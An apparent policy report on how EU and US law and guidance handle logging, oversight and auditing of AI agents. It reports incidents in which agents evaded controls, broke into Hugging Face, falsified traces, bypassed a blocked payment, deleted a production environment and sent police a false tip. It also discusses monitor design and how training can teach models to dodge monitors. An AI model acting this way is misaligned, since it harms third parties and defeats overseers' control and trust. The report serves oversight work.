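The fixed format matters most because it lets a program multiply an order's price by its quantity and compare the result with a limit in well under a millisecond. No such calculation exists for a change to a supplier's records or an email that reveals a trade secret, so a monitor has to interpret text to judge them.

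Exchanges are also a place to enforce the rules, because they accept orders only from members and approved participants, while most websites accept any request with a valid login, even a stolen one. Registration lets the SEC identify and fine the firm responsible when a program breaks the rules, whereas Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in.

Every broker also had a financial reason to improve its controls, whatever the SEC did, because Knight lost $460 million from its own fault. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, damaged another company. A developer or deployer that does not bear the cost of its agents' mistakes has less reason to pay for checks, so a legal duty is more important for agents than it was for brokers.

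The comparison works best where agents have to act through a controlled channel, as they do when they move money. Banks receive payment instructions in a fixed format from customers they have identified, so a regulator could require limits on the size, number and daily total of agents' payments. Such limits would stop an invoice agent that began sending thousands of payments, as Knight's router did with its orders, but not one that sent a single payment of 4,800 euros to the wrong account, because the amount and format would look normal.

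## Why do the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027?

The EU makes trading firms monitor their programs in real time, but it has no comparable rule for AI agents. The nearest equivalent is a set of logging and oversight duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, which cover only "high-risk" AI systems. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved the start to 2 December 2027. The start was delayed because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

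### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

The Act defines high risk mainly by what a system is for. According to the National Law Review, one group is AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. The other is AI used in eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice.

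The Act calls the developer a "provider", and a company that builds a system only for its own use counts as one too.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | When someone looks at what the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | No set time |
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | During use |
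| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No set time |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it as the instructions require, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | During use |
| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release | Under the developer's own plan |
| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Usually within 15 days of learning of the incident |

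Article 12 leaves most of the log's content open. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the log must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after release, and monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, such as cameras that recognise faces. According to the list reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, these systems must log the times of each use, the database checked, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

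For other high-risk uses, the developer has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not specifically require an agent's log to name the person who delegated a task or show what an approver saw. It also does not require a hash chain or any other protection against later changes to the log.

Six months of logs would have been enough for the investigation at Anthropic, which found its earliest intrusion about three months after it happened. The reporting deadline would have helped less because it starts when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that takes three months to notice one can still report it on time.

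Article 14 gives the most detail on what people must be able to do while a system is running. The deployer's staff must be able to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar control. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can provide this oversight by letting a person approve or reject a proposed action and logging the decision, as long as the software requests approval at the right moments. But people often approve dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, so a company could log every human approval and still have very little protection.

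### One agent in two departments

Suppose the invoice company buys a general office agent and uses it in two departments. In accounts, the agent pays suppliers up to 5,000 euros without asking anyone. In human resources, it reads and ranks 200 job applications, and a manager reads the ranking before deciding whom to interview.

The agent has far more autonomy in the accounts department, where it can send 4,800 euros to a stranger before anyone checks the payment. But paying invoices is not listed in Annex III, so the high-risk duties don't apply there, though other laws, such as those on accounting, may still require records of the payments. In human resources, the same software would need automatic logs, human oversight and incident reports, even though a person makes every decision, because ranking applicants is an employment use covered by Annex III.

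A developer can argue that a particular Annex III system poses no significant risk, but it has to document that assessment and register the system. That argument would be hard to make for a system that ranks people for jobs.

The company may also take on the developer's duties. If the vendor sold the agent for general office work and the company used it for hiring, the company would legally become the developer of a high-risk system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the vendor would then have to help by supplying documentation, information about known failure modes and some technical access. The vendor would be exempt if it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk uses.

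Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, the vendor of a general-purpose system can avoid the high-risk duties only if it consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the vendor's other materials showed that the agent could screen applicants.

Classifying systems by use leaves out some of the most damaging failures. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Neither writing software nor testing a model's hacking skills is one of the eight high-risk areas, so the high-risk duties would probably not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, even if they had started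 years earlier.

### Does an outsider have to watch?

No article requires an outsider to check an agent's actions as they happen. The nearest duty is Article 26(5), which requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Gardhouse and colleagues suggest in a footnote that this may amount to a real-time auditing obligation, depending on the instructions. If the instructions told the invoice company to check each ranking before using it, the company would have to do so. But the developer writes those instructions, and the deployer's own staff do the checking.

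Outsiders are involved before release and after something goes wrong. Independent testing bodies must assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale, but among the Annex III uses this currently applies only to biometric systems. Developers may also test a system in a "regulatory sandbox", a time-limited trial that a national authority supervises. Every EU country must have access to one by 2 August 2027. Once a system is in use, authorities can demand its documentation and, under certain conditions, its source code.

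The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds stronger powers for the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. These powers cover most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. ChatGPT Agent would be an example, since OpenAI makes both the agent and the model. The AI Office can order such a company to give access to its system and to retain data, and it can appoint independent auditors to help.

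The AI Office could use those powers to set up something like an embedded evaluator whom the company had not chosen. An order to retain data could also stop a company from deleting traces after the six months. However, the law doesn't require the AI Office to do either, and it has no provision on a live feed of an agent's actions. The powers also don't cover AI in regulated products or in critical infrastructure, where some irreversible actions would do the most harm.

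### How the dates moved

The Commission proposed the delay in 2025. The European Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and was due to take effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

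| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The new dates apply to the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring after release and incident reports, are in a different chapter, whose start date of 2 August 2026 the Omnibus did not change. These two duties formally apply already, but they probably bind nobody yet, because they concern high-risk systems and the article that defines those systems starts only in December 2027. The Commission's guidance on how to plan the monitoring is not due until September 2027.

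Some systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the new start date only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that further units of the same model can also go on sale without new obligations. A vendor could therefore release a hiring agent in November 2027 and sell it for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those meant for private employers have no final deadline.

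The exemption's effect on agents depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers often replace the model inside an agent without changing the rest of the software, and this can greatly alter the agent's behaviour. If regulators treat a new model as a significant change, most agents will lose the exemption quickly. If they don't, the exemption could cover systems that behave quite differently from the ones on sale in 2027.

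### Late standards and the case against waiting

The European Commission justified its proposal by pointing to problems that companies and other interested parties had raised in consultations throughout 2025. Lawmakers were more specific in the final law, citing the late arrival of standards, other technical specifications and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities. They thought keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than it was worth.

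Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. For example, a standard could specify which events a hiring agent has to log. Without one, the company has to decide for itself, and the regulator may disagree.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. Three years later, Gardhouse and Oueslati described them as unfinished and delayed to late 2026. Most members of the committee writing them come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but many lack the money or don't know they can. If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write its own binding specifications.

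If the standards are ready by the late-2026 target, companies would have about a year to prepare. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start on time even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers agree to another delay. To avoid that delay, the Omnibus asks the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time.

Digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights and Amnesty International, opposed the wider package of changes because they said it weakened people's protections. The delay harms people such as the 200 job applicants, who will wait 16 months longer for the right to an agent that keeps records and is overseen by someone competent. The exemption for existing systems makes this worse by rewarding vendors for releasing early.

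The lack of standards is also a weaker excuse for delaying logging than for delaying any other duty. Developers can't easily show that an agent is "accurate" when nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy, but they can store tool calls, results and approvals today with little technical work. A company that logged in its own format might have to pay to change it later, but that would cost much less than having no evidence after an incident. The new date postpones all the high-risk requirements together, although lawmakers could have required logging from 2026 and postponed only the harder ones.

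The missing authorities are a better reason for delay. If a country has nobody to receive an incident report or inspect a log, a company that ignores the rules gains an advantage over one that follows them. Even so, the logs would help companies investigate their own failures, and authorities could inspect them once they were ready.

### Duties that already apply to model developers

A separate part of the Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models inside most agents. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They depend on the model's capabilities rather than its use, so OpenAI has the same duties whether a customer's agent pays invoices or screens applicants.

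Every developer of such a model must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, protect them from intruders and report serious incidents, according to the National Law Review. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

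A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test the model with tools, as an agent would use it, and the code gives independent outside evaluators an important role in the assessment. They must also submit a risk report by the time they release the model.

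These rules are more relevant than the high-risk duties to what went wrong in the summer of 2026, when agents evaded their developers' controls and attacked other companies' systems. It is less clear how far they apply to models that a company uses only internally. This matters because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Neither the Act nor the code requires a model developer to record each action customers' agents take. The code mentions tools for monitoring incidents and ways to identify agents, but only as optional safeguards. An invoice agent could therefore run on a model that complies fully with the law and still leave no record an auditor could use.

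### Where the Act fits agents badly

Lawmakers wrote the Act before capable agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that it applies to agents in principle but works poorly for them in practice, with problems in five areas.

| Area | What the Act provides | Problem with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The developer declares how accurate the system is | Many tasks have no single correct answer, such as deciding who gets scarce housing aid |
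| Misuse | The developer protects the system against familiar attacks, such as corrupted training data | The rules do not address prompt injection specifically |
| Privacy | The developer checks its data before release | Agents go on collecting data after release, from parts of life that people keep separate |
| Fairness | Some deployers assess the effects on people's rights before use | The assessment is occasional, and private employers are exempt |
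| Oversight | People can follow the system and stop it | Agents act too fast to follow, and some actions cannot be undone |

The oversight problem affects auditing most directly. A stop button must halt the system in a safe state, but an agent that has already paid the wrong supplier may have no safe state to return to. The Act also requires the developer to design and explain oversight measures, while the deployer must assign competent staff but has no clear duty to put those measures into practice. The hiring agent could come with a screen for reviewing each rejected applicant, and the company might still be within the law if its staff rarely opened it.

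The second weakness is that no single company sees everything an agent does. The model, the agent and the tools may come from three different companies, and the Act hardly regulates companies that only supply tools. After a serious incident, the developer of a high-risk system has to investigate, but it may need the other companies' logs to establish the cause. It also has no specific duty to send its findings to the authorities.

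The third is that developers supply most of their information before release, while an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer regulators to have a continuing view of how agents behave in use, which is close to the purpose of real-time auditing, but they do not explain how this would work.

Courts and regulators have barely applied the Act to agents, and this legal analysis of it may be too pessimistic in places. For example, deployers have to follow the developer's instructions, and a court could read that as a duty to use the oversight measures. The analysis has stronger support for its claim that systems are hard to classify. It cites a 2023 study in which experts could not settle the risk category of nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. That study came out before the Act was final, and the draft guidelines of 2026 should resolve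 some of those cases.

New standards and guidance could fix several of these problems without a new law, but no standard can add invoice payments or software development to Annex III. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain what human oversight means for an autonomous agent, how to manage data it collects continuously, and how to judge its performance on open-ended tasks. They also want the AI Office to tell model developers how to limit loss of control over agents, and who is responsible when several agents acting together cause harm.

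The Omnibus does little about agents. It lists "Agentic AI" under other emerging technologies in a set of codes that testing bodies use to describe their expertise. The code helps establish who is qualified to assess an agent, but it gives the agent's operator no new duty.

### Who would read the logs

The EU's AI Office and national authorities will share supervision. If the invoice company's agent came from OpenAI and ran on an OpenAI model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, and a national authority would supervise the invoice company. If a smaller vendor built the agent on the same model, the national authority would supervise both the vendor and the invoice company, and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

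The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, according to a Commission page that Gardhouse and colleagues cite. Its target was 140. The staff work in six units, several of which promote AI or fund research, and only two of which are responsible for agents. The experts who led work on the code of practice recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone and 200 across all work on the Act.

The AI Office's pay makes it hard to recruit technical staff. Its senior technical staff earn a base salary of about $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AISI and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR. It is also unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power it needs to test advanced models, whereas AISI has priority access to national supercomputers.

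The European Parliament and Council responded with a new clause that promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. Another provision, which may help more, lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its supervision from a company that it finds has broken the rules. This would pay for investigations that find a violation, but not for routine checks of companies that comply.

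The AI Office also works much more slowly than an agent. If a national authority suspects that a company the AI Office supervises has broken the law, it can ask the Office to step in. The Office then has up to four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't.

Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Omnibus confirms that this work ran late, and Gardhouse and colleagues found in mid-2026 that countries were still deciding how to structure and staff the authorities. Germany's draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body, which would also have to run a sandbox and a help desk for companies. An authority of that size could investigate complaints and inspect a sample of logs, but not monitor thousands of companies' agents in real time.

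## What do US federal and state rules require, and from when?

The United States has no general law that requires a company to log an AI agent's actions or show the log to an outsider. Federal agencies have published voluntary guidance, and six large companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The binding rules come from the states and mostly cover companies that build the most powerful models. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices therefore has few new duties. California's main law took effect in January 2026, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027.

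### Where the 2027 date comes from

*The Federal Agent Regulation Gap* (Nair, 2026) claims that the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does policy research for Congress, has confirmed that no federal guidance on agents exists. It also claims that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidelines, will not finish its own guidance on agents until 2027 or later. The article appears to be machine-written and gives no source for the 2027 date, but both claims have some basis.

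The 3 February version of the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes a Defense Department information centre as saying it knew of no official guidance or policies "yet specifically on agentic AI". CRS did not present this as its own finding. The centre had published a study of agents in June 2025, so the remark may already have been old when CRS quoted it.

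It was certainly out of date by 30 April 2026, when security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published voluntary guidance, "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services". The guidance advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, monitor them rigorously and make clear who is accountable for them, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026). It also warns that incomplete logs of an agent's decisions, tool use and data access make auditing harder, according to *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

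The 2027 date seems to come from a different NIST project. NIST keeps a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use for their own systems. An "overlay" adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. An overlay for AI agents could explain how the existing controls on access and logging apply to them. In May 2026 Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering group, said a draft overlay for agents would appear between late summer and early autumn. NIST planned to finish the guidance "by 2027", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

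NIST appears to have missed the date for the draft. On 20 October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed single agents and groups of agents as "proposed use cases". The only outline available for download was for predictive AI and dated from January. NIST normally publishes a draft, collects comments and revises, so "2027 or later" is now a more realistic estimate than "by 2027".

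Even a finished overlay would be only advice for private companies, unless a contract or another law required them to follow it.

### When an agent's action counts as a control incident

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed advice on 16 October 2026. Their ten "key practices" cover incidents that occur while a company trains or tests agents. The document's title uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

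The document defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or keeping people in charge of it. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to National Law Review, the agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions.

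"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. The same payment by the invoice agent could therefore fall inside or outside the definition:

| What happened | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| An attacker planted the notice about the new account, and the agent obeyed it | Not a control incident, because an attacker instructed the agent |
| The supplier really had changed banks, and the agent paid without the required approval | A control incident, if the breach was significant |
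| The agent edited the supplier database to get around a blocked payment, with no attacker involved | A control incident, if the breach was significant |
| The agent tried this, but another check stopped the payment | Possibly a near-miss |

On the day of the payment, the company may not know whether the notice is genuine. Either way, it should preserve the same evidence and stop the agent, and classify the incident later. The classification is still useful for research, because an agent that breaks rules unprompted needs a different remedy from one that an attacker has fooled. But counts of control incidents will leave out prompt injection, one of the main ways agents go wrong.

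### What the ten practices ask for

The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Before a run starts, the operator should give agents only the access they need and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway. It should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That assumption would have helped Anthropic, whose staff believed their practice environment was offline. Senior leaders should accept the risk before a run begins, but one risk assessment can cover several runs.

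While agents run, the operator should monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, using real-time monitors among other tools. Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or the logs. The operator should also attack its own monitors to find weaknesses and plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

If something goes wrong, the operator should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the shutdown policy should cover a monitor that fails or has been tampered with. This is stricter than ordinary practice in many companies, where work continues when a monitor fails.

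The agencies want evidence close to an audit record, including tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which an investigator can reconstruct tool calls and reasoning, as well as actions that a control rejected. People should verify the key facts, and the operator should cross-check its analysis with a model from a different family. METR's August investigation relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the traces of agents, some of which were copies of the same model, so a second developer's model would have been a useful check.

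Before restarting, the operator should test that its controls work and show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If the incident happened in training, the repair must not teach the model to hide such behaviour. Penalising every run in which a monitor detected misconduct could make the model better at avoiding the monitor.

The operator should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. It should also tell NIST and NSA about control incidents and near-misses, in addition to any reports the law requires.

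These practices cover monitoring, blocking and record-keeping. The document also recommends that independent auditors assess the operator's controls and detection methods, but not that they follow the agents' actions live. Of the US federal documents on agents described here, it comes closest to real-time auditing. Its main weakness is that operators can ignore any part of it without penalty.

The document also has a narrow intended audience, mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it says the practices may also apply to deployers. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises this narrow focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the actions affected an outside party,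 and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

His other complaint is that the list of things to monitor leaves out login systems, access tokens and service accounts. The point is sound, because a deployed agent acts through these, and their logs, which belong to someone other than the agent, can fill gaps in the agent's own log. Mitiga sells security services to the companies he thinks the document neglects, so he has an interest in the argument. He also understates what the practices offer victims, because Hugging Face needed the prompt notice and transcript they provide in July.

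The practices may gain some legal force without a new law. The two lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed or used an AI system reasonably. If so, a claimant could ask why a developer had no automatic shutdown when NIST had recommended one. Insurers and customers could also put the definitions into questionnaires and contracts. This is a prediction, and one of the lawyers belongs to a NIST task force on AI, but courts often consider government guidance when they assess negligence.

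### What NIST still considers missing

NIST Internal Report 8621, published in November, describes gaps in how organisations handle AI incidents. It collects participants' views from a workshop NIST held on 14 May with more than 400 people from government, companies, universities and civil society. It does not measure how common each problem is.

One monitoring gap is that ordinary security tools, which track networks, devices and logins, may not detect a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. On a network monitor, for example, the invoice agent's payment would look like any other connection to the bank. According to ExecutiveGov, participants wanted records from the "reasoning layer", meaning data on how an agent reached and carried out its decisions.

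Another is containment. Security teams usually isolate an infected computer, but an agent may be using several connected services at once. Participants therefore proposed basing containment on the agent's permissions and credentials. This is consistent with Zhu and Wang's finding that closing an agent's program can leave its scheduled work in place.

Incidents are hard to investigate because an AI system may behave differently when someone repeats the same conditions. Investigators therefore depend more on the original record than they would with ordinary software, and that record may belong to a model provider, a cloud company or a reseller. Participants recommended contracts that give customers audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and a promise to preserve evidence. The invoice company could ask its vendor for these terms without waiting for a regulator.

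MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and is considering one part on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It will also examine whether SP 800-92, its guide to log management, needs to cover a model's history and the evidence an investigator would want.

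On 27 October NIST also set out ten principles for systems that identify agents and control their access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. Its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that existing standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide. The principles would suit the invoice agent better than the October practices do, because NIST wrote the principles for organisations that use agents as well as for those that build them.

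### What the White House accord promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
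2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

The arrangement is similar to how large financial companies separate the people who take risks from those who check them. It would also address one failure at OpenAI, where leaders responsible for incident response did not know what the agents' message board was. A board committee that received regular reports might have asked about the message board, but only if staff had recognised its importance and reported it.

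The accord originally had no detailed timetable. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* cites a White House statement for those dates.

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place internal controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas |
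| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The first controls deadline requires a company only to announce how it will proceed, so a company could meet it while its monitors still had serious gaps. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may begin work with no common standard to audit against. Starting early could help if the auditors influence the standards, but they would then be auditing against standards they had helped to write.

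Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different checks. OpenAI already counts its agreements with four outside assessors towards the accord, although the assessors' tasks are narrow.

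The accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. An interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report could recommend rules but not impose them. Counting from the announcement, it is due about 1 February 2027, the day after the deadline for the minimum standards.

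The accord changes little directly for an invoice company. It covers the training and deployment of the signatories' models, particularly where they involve cybersecurity or biological and chemical threats. None of the four layers requires a developer to show a customer what the customer's agent did.

### A bill on agent logs

The bill most closely related to auditing is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) introduced on 3 September 2026. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it would direct NIST to write standards for using agents securely. The standards would cover continuous verification of agents' actions, tests of agents' security and reliability, and tamper-proof logs. They would also call on organisations to keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all their agents.

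An inventory would address unregistered "shadow agents". Gottheimer says he wants companies to identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". That would help with an agent inside the company's own systems, but much less with one that arrives from outside with a stolen login, as Hugging Face's intruders did.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, and CISA would work to apply them across civilian agencies. The standards could still have a wide effect, because a vendor that adds proper logs to its product for government customers may sell the same version to everyone. Security companies such as Palo Alto Networks support the bill and could gain business from it.

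NIST would have one year after enactment to produce the standards. The bill lapses if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and a member of the next Congress would then have to reintroduce it. If this Congress passed the bill in its last days, the standards would be due around the end of 2027. If the next Congress passed it in June 2027, they would be due in June 2028, and contractors would need time to comply after that.

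Three other bills take different approaches:

- Senator Mark Warner's bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down a model it considers too dangerous.
- Senator Edward Markey would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and risks from AI, with no power to regulate.

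Each proposal would supply something that the voluntary evaluators lack. Warner's bill covers who is competent to assess a vendor, while Lieu and Moran's covers the power to order a halt. Markey's board could investigate without the company's invitation, if Congress gave it the power to demand records. But Sabin reported in September that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress, and that US officials were urging other G20 countries to regulate AI lightly.

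### Federal pressure on state laws

The administration has tried to limit state rules as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers burdensome.

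An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Companies have to comply with a state law until Congress overrides it with a federal law or a court blocks it for conflicting with federal law or the Constitution. The order may still discourage a state from passing a new law, since defending it in court costs money and the state could lose federal funds.

Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that reporting the same incident to several states, under different definitions and deadlines, takes time a developer could spend responding to the incident. Their argument is stronger if the national rule would replace the state duties with comparable ones. According to Nair, the Great American AI Act, a bill from June 2026, would make the governance of frontier models a national matter but does not address agents.

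The elections of 3 November 2026 matter to this dispute mainly because a new Congress begins in January, when pending bills to override state laws or regulate agents will lapse. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them. New York's law is due to take effect two days before the new Congress begins.

### California's and New York's laws for large developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model belongs in its strictest group. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

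Those large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the use of outside assessors, though the law doesn't require a developer to hire one. It must also cover risks from models used only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. California therefore gets regular information about unreleased models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

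Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
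3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A misdirected payment of 4,800 euros would be far below that, and a break-in that hurts nobody may not count either. The Hugging Face breach would have to fall under the fourth kind. Some agents did falsify their traces, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But a lawyer for the developer could argue that the falsifications were small experiments and did not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

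SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. This gives staff a way to raise concerns that does not depend on an evaluator's contract. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, though the publicity would probably do more harm than the penalty to a company with revenue in the tens of billions.

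New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It likewise requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but gives them only 72 hours to report. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

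Slow detection can still delay a report by months, as it can under the EU's deadline. The Mitiga co-founder cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. Neither state requires a monitor that would shorten such a delay.

### Illinois's annual audits and California's plans for auditors

Illinois has gone further on outside checks. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, so these audits will no longer be voluntary. They will still be periodic reviews, which rely on stored records. If an agent misbehaved in January and the auditor arrived in December, the auditor would need records almost a year old, and a developer that deleted its traces after six months would no longer have them.

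Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The plan therefore depended on the state withdrawing approval from lenient certifiers.

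Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that the law requires, and the public could report misconduct by them. Enrolment would make auditors easier to find and discipline, but it would not show that they can read an agent's trace. Later versions of either bill may differ.

| Measure | From | Who is bound | Main duty | Legal force | Must anyone check actions live? |
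|---|---|---|---|---|---|
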